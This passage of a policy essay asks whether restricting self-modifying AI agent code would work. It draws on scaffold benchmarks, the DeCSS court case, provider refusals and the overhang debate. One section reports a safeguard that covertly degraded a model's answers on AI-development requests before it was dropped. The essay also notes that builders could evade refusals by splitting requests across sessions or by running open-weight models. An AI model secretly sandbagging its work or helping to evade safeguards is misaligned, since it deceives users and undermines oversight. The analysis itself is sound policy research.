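The type of work may explain this. A bug repair usually changes a few functions and follows a familiar routine, which developers may have trained their models to perform. Rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines, and the agent has to decide what to examine, what to write first and how to check the result. AI research is probably more like rebuilding a program than repairing a bug, so better models won't necessarily make scaffolds less important for the work that worries lawmakers.

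Hu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and allowed 300 steps per program instead of ProgramBench's usual 1,000. Both choices could have changed how much the larger scaffold helped.

### A small scaffold with five additions

OpenCode's advantage on whole programs could come from thousands of small fixes or from a few important parts. To find out, Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, which is mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of addition that they could switch on separately. They tried each addition on all 200 ProgramBench programs with the two strongest models. The table gives the change in score, in points:

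| Addition | What it does | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | Read, write, edit and find files without the shell | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Specialised helpers | Helper agents study the original program, compare the new one with it and review the result | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| General helpers | Helper agents for requirements, design, coding, testing and repair | Loss | Loss |
| Planning | The agent keeps a short to-do list | Small gain | Small gain |
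| Skills | The agent can load written advice when it needs it | Gain | Larger gain |
| Context compression | The scaffold shortens or summarises older material | −4.86 | −3.85 |

With everything switched on, NanoHarness came close to the commercial-grade scaffolds:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | NanoHarness | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88 | 50.25 | 51.68 | 52.33 |
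| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14 | 51.35 | 52.48 | 52.76 |

NanoHarness recovered 78% of Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 81% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rest of Claude Code's half a million lines added at most about 2 points on this benchmark. This is the best evidence against the claim that the danger lies in tooling and accumulated engineering.

The helpful additions mainly changed how the agent investigated the original program. When the agent rebuilt jq, a tool for processing data, in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original 133 times without covering the main functions, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent investigated too little. It ran the original only three times before it started writing, and its version passed 62% of the tests.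 In NanoHarness it ran the original 45 times, and its version passed 75%.

These examples also show a weakness in the comparison. One of the specialised helpers compares the new program's behaviour with the original's, which is what ProgramBench scores, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode must handle any task a user brings. Hu and colleagues did not test NanoHarness on other kinds of work, where it might recover much less of the lead.

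NanoHarness also had expert designers who had studied Claude Code and Codex. It shows that a little code can be enough, but a coding model working alone might not choose the right additions. General helpers lowered the score, even though they sound about as sensible as specialised ones.

Context compression is one detail that a builder has to get right. It cut the text sent to the two models by 54% and 77%, but probably removed details that the agent needed later. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a better result from a scaffold that shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent was stuck. It completed more SWE-bench repairs than an unmodified version when the context limit was tight, and about as many when the limit was generous. A rule for when to compress is easy to state once known, but someone without the original code might need many test runs to find it.

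### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Another test of the engineering claim is whether a scaffold improves as its fixes accumulate. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with one self-hosted open-weight model. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

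The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant trend. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases scored 39%. Average tokens per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase the paper's abstract describes as "nearly double".

Two changes probably account for much of the increase. The text that the scaffold sends at the start of a task grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These effects multiply because the scaffold resends the whole history on every turn.

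A single release could greatly change token use or the share of tasks solved. One release, a day after the previous one, rewrote the search tools and the format of tool outputs. Token use rose by 52%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. Another release included a five-line change to the default settings that control how the model picks words, and the share of tasks solved rose from 27% to 34%.

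The five-line change may have had no effect, though it looks like a clear example of a small fix that a rewrite would miss. A 7-point difference between releases is about two standard errors, judging by how often the two runs of a release disagreed. Chance alone would produce one or two changes that large among 34 updates.

The study is limited to one product, one fairly small model and 50 tasks, only five of them hard, with a ten-minute limit on each attempt. With 35 releases, the correlation of 0.21 between release order and score is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a moderate improvement. The score also doesn't measure features such as translated menus, which one release added.

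The study is also limited because Qwen Code began as a modified copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so even the first release in the study had an established product's engineering behind it. The results are evidence that several more months of work added little to bug repair, just as a year of work on Claude Code added little in Liu and Han's tests. They don't show that the first version would have been easy to write.

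### Faults that appear only in long runs

Most of these benchmark tasks take minutes or hours, and a run of the DGM takes two weeks. Short tasks can hide the value of small fixes. Suppose that each step of a run has a probability ε of a fault that ends the run. The chance of completing n steps is then

(1 − ε)^n

As an invented example, a quick rewrite might fail this way once in 1,000 steps and a mature scaffold once in 10,000. On a 50-step task, the rewrite would finish 95% of the time and the mature scaffold 99.5%, so a benchmark would show a gap of four or five percentage points. On a 5,000-step task, the mature scaffold would finish 61% of the time and the rewrite less than 1%.

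Rare faults are also slow to find, since a fault that occurs once in 10,000 steps takes 10,000 steps on average to appear. Users do much of this testing for popular scaffolds. Gemini CLI, for example, received 9,951 issue reports in 224 days, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues. A person with a private rewrite has no other users to report its faults.

This is the most plausible form of the engineering claim, but it applies poorly to the programs a code restriction would probably name. The DGM and its successors are research code with few users, so they have had little chance to accumulate such fixes. They can also survive most faults. The DGM discards a broken child and continues from an older version, so only a fault in the outer loop or the archive is likely to end the run.

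An evolved scaffold is an exception, because a rewrite based on the paper would lack the changes found by the search that produced the scaffold. However, a person with the right tooling can run another search.

### Why tooling is harder to replace than code

A coding model can write a test in seconds, but a useful set of test tasks takes much more work. Each task needs a real problem, a known solution, and an environment in which an old version of the software still installs and runs. Even in SWE-bench Verified, which software engineers had reviewed, Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded eight tasks because the environment failed even with the correct fix applied.

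Broken test environments are more damaging than ordinary bugs. When a scaffold crashes, its owner can see that something is wrong, but a broken test environment makes a good agent appear to have failed, and a search that relies on the test will throw away good edits.

Makers of established scaffolds don't always have good tests of agent performance either. Qwen Code's developers maintain more than 300 automated tests, which check that the program's parts work, but none of the public ones measures how many coding tasks the agent solves. The release that used 52% more tokens passed them all. Someone who copied these tests along with the code could confirm that the program ran, but not that the agent was any good.

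Computing power is also an obstacle, and a model can't produce it by writing code. Hu and colleagues estimate that their experiments, which sent more than 30 billion tokens to the models, cost over $7,000. Ben Sghaier and colleagues needed several weeks of computation to compare 35 releases. A stronger coding model may need fewer attempts, but someone still has to pay to run and check them.

Someone who lacks accumulated engineering may be able to produce a replacement with good tooling. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that builds scaffolds for defensive security agents from a few hundred practice attempts. A scaffold built for Gemma-4-31B raised its success rate by 32.2 points, compared with 24.5 for one built for a different model. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), an automatic search with Claude Code found a scaffold that outperformed the hand-engineered Terminus-KIRA with Claude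 Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2's command-line tasks.

The results are less encouraging on held-out tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds on Terminal-Bench tasks that the search had not used. The search raised scores by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left them unchanged with GPT-5.4, and lowered them by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The general improvements that years of use might produce seem harder to find by search.

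Good tests and enough computing power are therefore often more useful than the code, because they let someone try to rebuild or improve a scaffold. Someone with only the code can run the scaffold but has no reliable way to improve it.

### Models trained for one scaffold

So far the comparisons have treated the scaffold and the model as separate, but developers sometimes train a model on records of agents at work in a particular scaffold. Losing that scaffold can then be costly. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four such models in four scaffolds, along with the two models they came from. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

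| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 50.8 | 26.2 |

The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands records, lost 29 points when it moved to mini-SWE-agent. Two other drops in the table are larger, although Liu and Han cite this one as the largest. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent even though its training data came in several formats. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls.

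Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gaps to training, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But base models can lose just as large a share of their scores. Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the Nebius model lost 59%. The trained models also scored higher than their base models in 15 of the 16 combinations. A model that loses the scaffold it works best with seems to lose much of the benefit of its training, but rarely all of it.

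A person could retrain the model for a scaffold that remains available. Thangarajah and colleagues trained another open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful runs in Claude Code. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode, and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-SWE-agent. So a few hundred successful runs can fit a model to a scaffold, though most of the gain doesn't carry over to other scaffolds. Collecting such runs again takes tasks, tests and computing power.

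Developers can also fit the scaffold to the model. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained model solved 24.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, and 35.0% when it ran in a scaffold that the researchers had developed alongside the model. The number of tasks on which it submitted no change fell from 155 to 64.

Some scaffolds work well with models they weren't made for. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested a scaffold that a search had produced with GPT-5.3-Codex on six other models, and all six improved on Terminal-Bench, by between 4 and 23 points. A user of Claude Opus 5.5 would lose little by giving up a coding scaffold, since the model did about equally well in all three that Liu and Han tested. Restricting a scaffold would most affect people who rely on a small open-weight model trained for it.

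### Know-how that nobody has written down

Experienced developers know things about their scaffolds that are not in the code or its documentation, such as which test failures to ignore and which promising ideas have already failed. Sociologists call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge, and it may be impossible to write down completely.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about tacit knowledge and dangerous technology in a 1995 paper on nuclear weapons design. They interviewed weapons designers at American laboratories, who used computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave. The programs were imperfect, and designers learned when to trust them by comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests over many years. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that "uninvention", a partial loss of the world's ability to design such weapons, could occur even with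 the documents intact if testing stopped and the designers retired without training successors.

The history of nuclear weapons gives the argument some support. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it, yet the Soviet programme needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, but took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb. Much of this time went into producing plutonium, which is closer to tooling than to know-how, so tacit knowledge probably mattered less than the dates suggest.

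An important weakness in the comparison with agents is that a copied scaffold runs as well as the original, whatever its new owner knows, while someone with a description of a bomb still has to build it. Tacit knowledge matters only to someone who has to rebuild the scaffold, adapt it or find out why it has stopped improving.

Software developers also publish far more about their work than bomb designers could. Qwen Code's public history contains nearly 4,000 changes from about 200 days, many with an explanation or discussion attached, and a coding assistant can read all of it. For open-source scaffolds, a model therefore has access to much of the knowledge that might otherwise have gone unrecorded, unless a restriction removes the history along with the code.

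Coding models could also weaken the barrier by learning from their own experiments, which cost a few dollars and take minutes, unlike underground nuclear tests. ELITE's edit to report failed shell commands, for example, is the kind of fix that developers usually learn to make from experience.

Other results suggest that models still lack some expert know-how. In τ^τ-Bench, for example, nearly all the builders missed a piece of design advice that an expert could state in one line. Experienced developers also directed the rewrites of Claude Code and Bun.

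### How to test whether models have the know-how

A direct test would take the faults that a scaffold's maintainers fixed over a year and count how many appear in a model's rewrite. If the maintainers fixed 200 faults and the rewrite had only 20 of them, the model would already have most of the relevant know-how. If the rewrite had 150, the original code would be worth a lot to someone who planned to use it heavily. The test would need faults that came to light after the model was trained, since otherwise the model might reproduce fixes from its training data.

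A second experiment could measure how much a scaffold's public history of changes and bug reports helps someone rebuild it. One group of builds would start from a description of the scaffold alone, and another would also get the history. Both would run for several weeks on held-out work with the same model. If the second group did much better, removing a project's public history would hinder a rebuilder more than the size of its code suggests.

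A third experiment could test whether the skill of the person directing the coding assistant still matters, which the first two would not show. Researchers could give novices and experienced scaffold developers the same assistant, budget and tests, and ask them to build a self-modifying agent. If the novices' agents improved as much on held-out tasks as the experienced developers' agents, tacit knowledge would no longer be much of a barrier. If they did much worse, a code restriction would mainly hinder inexperienced people.

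## What a restriction could still change

The fourth premise of the futility argument is that the people lawmakers want to stop could and would get round a restriction. This is much truer of some people than of others. A restriction that a criminal group ignores can still affect companies, universities and hobbyists, and its value depends on which of these groups pose the danger.

### Who would stop

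Companies and universities are the most likely to comply. Their researchers publish under their own names, and their lawyers read new laws. An academic would gain little from a secret copy of a restricted agent because they couldn't publish results from it. An AI company could still profit from using one internally, so a rule for companies would probably need inspections or protection for whistleblowers.

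Casual users are people who would try a self-modifying agent because it is easy to download. Many of them could afford to rebuild one, at a rough estimate of $189, but few could tell whether the result worked, so they would probably look for a version somebody else had rebuilt. The effect of a restriction on them therefore depends on whether GitHub and similar sites remove such versions.

A restriction on code would barely slow determined groups directly, such as criminals, developers outside the reach of US law, and individuals who badly want the agent. Rebuilding one would cost an estimated $7,500 at most, well below the $22,000 cost of the original DGM run.

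A restriction could indirectly slow groups that ignore it, because they benefit from what law-abiding researchers publish. ELITE, for example, cut the cost of a search from $45 to $8 and did better on held-out tasks. If open research stopped, a determined group would have to find the next such improvement by itself.

To see how much the mix of people matters, let h be a group's share of the expected harm and d the fraction of the group that a rule deters. If harm falls in proportion to the number of people who stop, the rule prevents a share of the total harm equal to

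h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Group | Share of users | Fraction deterred | Share of harm if determined groups are the main danger | Share of harm if large AI companies are the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and universities | 20% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Casual users | 75% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Determined groups | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The rule prevents 12% of the harm if determined groups are the main danger and 84% if companies are, although it stops 63% of users in both cases. A critic and a supporter could therefore agree on every fact about regeneration and still disagree about the rule, because they disagree about who the main danger is.

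The kind of recursive self-improvement that worries Casar takes a lot of computing power, which is a reason to put large AI companies near the top of the list. But their most capable scaffolds are private. Removing public repositories would not affect those, so only a rule against possessing or running such agents could achieve anything like the 84%.

### DeCSS, a short program that courts tried to suppress

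US courts have already dealt with a small program that anyone with the right skills could rewrite. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that removed CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine 2600, posted it on the magazine's website, and eight film studios sued under the DMCA's ban on tools for breaking copy protection.

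On January 20, 2000, a federal court in New York ordered Corley to take DeCSS down while the case continued. Corley obeyed, but kept linking to other sites that had the program, called this "electronic civil disobedience", and urged more sites to post it. In August the court made the order permanent and extended it to ban knowingly linking to copies. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that computer code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict this code because of what it does when it runs.

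The defence argued that an order against one publisher was futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found this argument troubling but rejected it, because it would let anyone facing such an order escape by persuading enough other people to break the law too. His reasoning applies less well to regeneration, since a coding assistant can rewrite a program even if nobody has spread copies to undermine the law.

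The order failed to make DeCSS unavailable. Programmers turned it into a long poem in haiku, printed it on T-shirts and encoded it in a prime number. Two programmers at MIT wrote a version in six or seven lines of Perl. The VideoLAN project in France produced libdvdcss, a separate library that does the same job by a different method, and the project's free video player still uses it.

Companies had a harder time. In 2004 a federal court in California barred 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed within months. In 2009 another judge there stopped RealNetworks from selling a similar product. Debian and Fedora, two widely used versions of the Linux operating system, still leave libdvdcss out of their official software collections, so their users have to get it elsewhere. The law failed to suppress the program, but it kept the program out of commercial products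 and made it slightly less convenient for everyone else.

The studios could count this as a partial success because the harm from copying films adds up over millions of people, so discouraging casual copiers protects sales even if determined pirates carry on. With self-modifying agents, a single group might cause most of the harm, and an obstacle that stops only casual users would then do little to reduce it.

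DeCSS was also easier to replace in some ways. It did one fixed job, and a person could check a rewrite by seeing whether a film played, so the testing cost v in R = (c + v) / p was close to zero. A self-modifying agent needs many rounds of testing. But rewriting DeCSS required people who understood the encryption, while someone who wants an agent can have a model write it.

The biggest difference is that an agent needs a model, and often a company that runs the model, while DeCSS needed only a disc and an ordinary computer.

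### What coding assistants refuse

Anyone who uses a hosted assistant to regenerate an agent sends every request to a company that can refuse it. Anthropic has an explicit safeguard against some requests for help with AI development. Anthropic introduced it with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and it operated secretly at first.

The original text described the safeguard as "not visible to the user". When it detected a request about frontier model development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it ran ("steering vectors"), or training a small set of additional weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

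Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about designing AI chips, purely to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The original text confirms the secrecy and mentions chip design, but it doesn't support "purely". In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says its reason is a fear of speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It adds that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms, so a commercial motive may well have played a part too.

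*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after the release and apologised. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to a weaker Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

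Secretly weakening the code would have hindered regeneration more than a visible refusal. A builder who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request or switch models, but one who unknowingly receives weakened code may spend days testing an agent that was never going to work. This lowers the chance of success p and wastes the testing cost v. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its first choice, saying that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it. But secret weakening would do the same damage to a legitimate researcher whose request set off the safeguard by mistake.

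Neither version was aimed at self-modifying scaffolds. The system card's examples are systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. These all concern the model M, while a request to write the DGM's loop concerns the scaffold S and looks much like ordinary programming. Anthropic also expects no effect on the vast majority of AI research.

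The category was still in force in late November. In *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, Anthropic says it covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. The guide lists Claude Opus 5.5 among the models with safety classifiers, programs that screen requests. Yet Ren, Rong and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to run ELITE on mini-SWE-agent, so the classifiers evidently did not prevent that kind of self-modification. It is less clear whether the category applies to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

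Even a successful refusal often leaves the builder with a capable model. When Fable 5 was released, the model that replaced it after a refusal was Claude Opus 4.8. The previous version, Opus 4.7, had already written coding agents that nearly matched or beat human-written ones in the Meta-Agent Challenge.

Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category, to discourage people from trying many variations. That raises the cost per attempt, c, only slightly. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a refused request with 100,000 tokens of code attached would cost 80 cents.

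The companies' general rules make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its models to produce training data, feedback or training tasks for models meant as substitutes for its own. Within that limit, they allow research and software development, and they have no rule about self-improving agents. The universal standards in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise forbid training a model on Claude's outputs without permission but don't mention agents that edit themselves. A user could therefore turn (S, M) into (S′, M) under both sets of rules but would break them by using the outputs to train a rival M′.

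OpenAI does treat self-improvement as a danger in its *Preparedness Framework*, which lists it as one of the areas in which the company tests its models and withholds very capable ones until it has adequate safeguards. That commitment covers what OpenAI releases and places no duty on customers who build agents.

A law could change what these policies forbid without either company rewriting them. Anthropic's policy prohibits breaking any law that applies where the user is, and OpenAI's prohibits illicit activities. If Congress banned self-modifying agents, an American who asked Claude or Codex to build one would break the provider's rules as well as the law. Both companies monitor for violations and can close accounts. They would also have a strong reason to extend their refusals to scaffolds, since helping a customer commit a crime could expose them to liability.

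The most useful effect of a restriction may be to hinder casual users. It would hinder them most because they are the least likely to have an alternative to the popular assistants.

Such refusals would be hard to make precise. A self-modifying agent consists of a file-editing tool, a test runner, a store of old versions and a loop, all of which ordinary software also has. A builder could ask for each part in a separate session and combine them without help. A classifier strict enough to catch this would also stop many people doing nothing wrong. Fable 5's safeguards had already sent all of its requests on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding ordinary programs, to a weaker model.

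Refusals also affect only outsiders. In a thread that Willison reproduces, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was restricting other people's use of its best model for frontier research while continuing to use it for the same purpose. He argued that if the aim were to slow recursive self-improvement, the leading lab should be the one to abstain, though he doesn't favour slowing it himself. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by contrast, calls Anthropic's reasons for keeping such help to itself "fully legitimate".

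A lab might do such work more carefully than its rivals, but refusing to do it for customers doesn't address a lawmaker's worries about the labs themselves.

### Models that run without a provider

Refusals and account closures don't affect people who run an open-weight model themselves. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. If every hosted provider refused to write self-modifying agents, a person with enough hardware would therefore be delayed by only those months, and only on tasks that open-weight models can't yet do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results in AgentSWE suggest that open-weight models can already do a good part of the work of writing self-modifying agents.

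The lag also matters less to someone who can wait. A rule made today has to work against next year's open-weight models, which will probably be better at writing agent code than today's hosted models.

Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. Because the strongest open-weight models are too large for a personal computer, many of their users rent computers or pay a company to run the model. Lawmakers could require those companies to refuse requests for the banned code too. The requirement would work about as well as for other hosted models, except that a user could move to a company abroad without changing models.

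Developers could instead try to leave a dangerous ability out of the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the model led open-weight models on one index in early December 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

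The filtering took away only 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. The model had presumably learned most of its hacking ability from general programming and problem-solving practice.

The effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed five successes in a row at the tested rates, its chance of working would drop from 61% to 35%. These figures come from a single test of one company's filter, and a more thorough filter might achieve more. But people with the model's weights could train it on the missing material.

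Filtering out the ability to build self-modifying agents would be even harder than filtering out hacking ability, because material about hacking has a recognisable subject. Editing an agent's scaffold takes the same skills as repairing any other program, so removing those skills would also remove the coding ability that many customers pay for. Removing papers on the DGM from the training data would be easy, but a user could paste one into the prompt.

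### The overhang objection

Some critics would say that a restriction is dangerous even if it works. If people stop improving scaffolds while models continue to get better, the models may acquire abilities that nobody notices, because no legal scaffold brings them out. When someone rebuilds or leaks a better scaffold, those abilities appear all at once. AI researchers call this buildup of unused ability an overhang.

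The overhang is the amount by which the best restricted scaffold outperforms the best legal one. A perfect restriction would deny people that same amount of performance. A restriction that achieves more while it holds therefore leads to a bigger jump in performance when it fails, and the jump can grow with every new model.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early argument along these lines in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He thought agents were weak at the time largely because few people had worked on them. He expected that once agents became profitable, investment would rise and developers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Making some of those improvements earlier would leave fewer to be made in a rush later.

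Christiano's main claim in the post is the more limited one that sharing information about what agents can and can't do reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment. This information includes test tasks, results, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. The claim supports publishing evaluations of a self-modifying agent more strongly than it supports publishing the code of one that is far better than any other available agent.

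One commenter on Christiano's post accepted that sharing information was probably good but doubted that better agents make AI safer. Christiano had hoped that agents would divide their work into steps that people could read, but the commenter expected developers to train models on whole tasks with rewards for success, which would move more of the planning inside the model. Another reader saw little value in early warnings, because nobody had a workable plan for acting on them, and preferred hard limits on capabilities. A third noted that a person can support sharing test results without welcoming better agents.

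Coding agents have since developed roughly as the first of these commenters expected, with newer models relying less on special tools. This reduces the overhang from scaffolds, because an ability the model itself has learned shows up even in a simple loop. For fixing bugs, where good scaffolds usually score within 5 points of each other, there may be little overhang left.

Where a performance gap exists, someone could close it quickly. In one ELITE run, the first accepted edit brought most of the gain, and a whole search took about five hours. If a restriction lapsed after three years, people might recover much of the lost performance within days.

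A sudden jump in capability is not necessarily worse than a gradual rise, however. Unless a restriction speeds up work on models, agents on the day it fails will be no more capable than they would have been without it, and they will have been less capable until then. The objection therefore depends on whether governments and companies would have used the years of gradual progress to prepare, and whether that preparation is worth more than the delay. The commenter who doubted that anyone had a plan would deny that they would have prepared.

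The overhang objection also conflicts with the futility argument, because a restriction that stops nobody can't hold back years of progress. If determined people can regenerate the code whenever they like, they are already using the ability, so it doesn't stay latent.

Universities and companies might obey the restriction while a few determined groups ignored it. Those groups' agents would then gain new abilities in secret, and the people who would normally measure and report those abilities would have stopped looking. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by exempting licensed evaluators. The evaluators would have to run their own self-modification searches, because testing the starting agent can't show what it will be able to do after editing itself.
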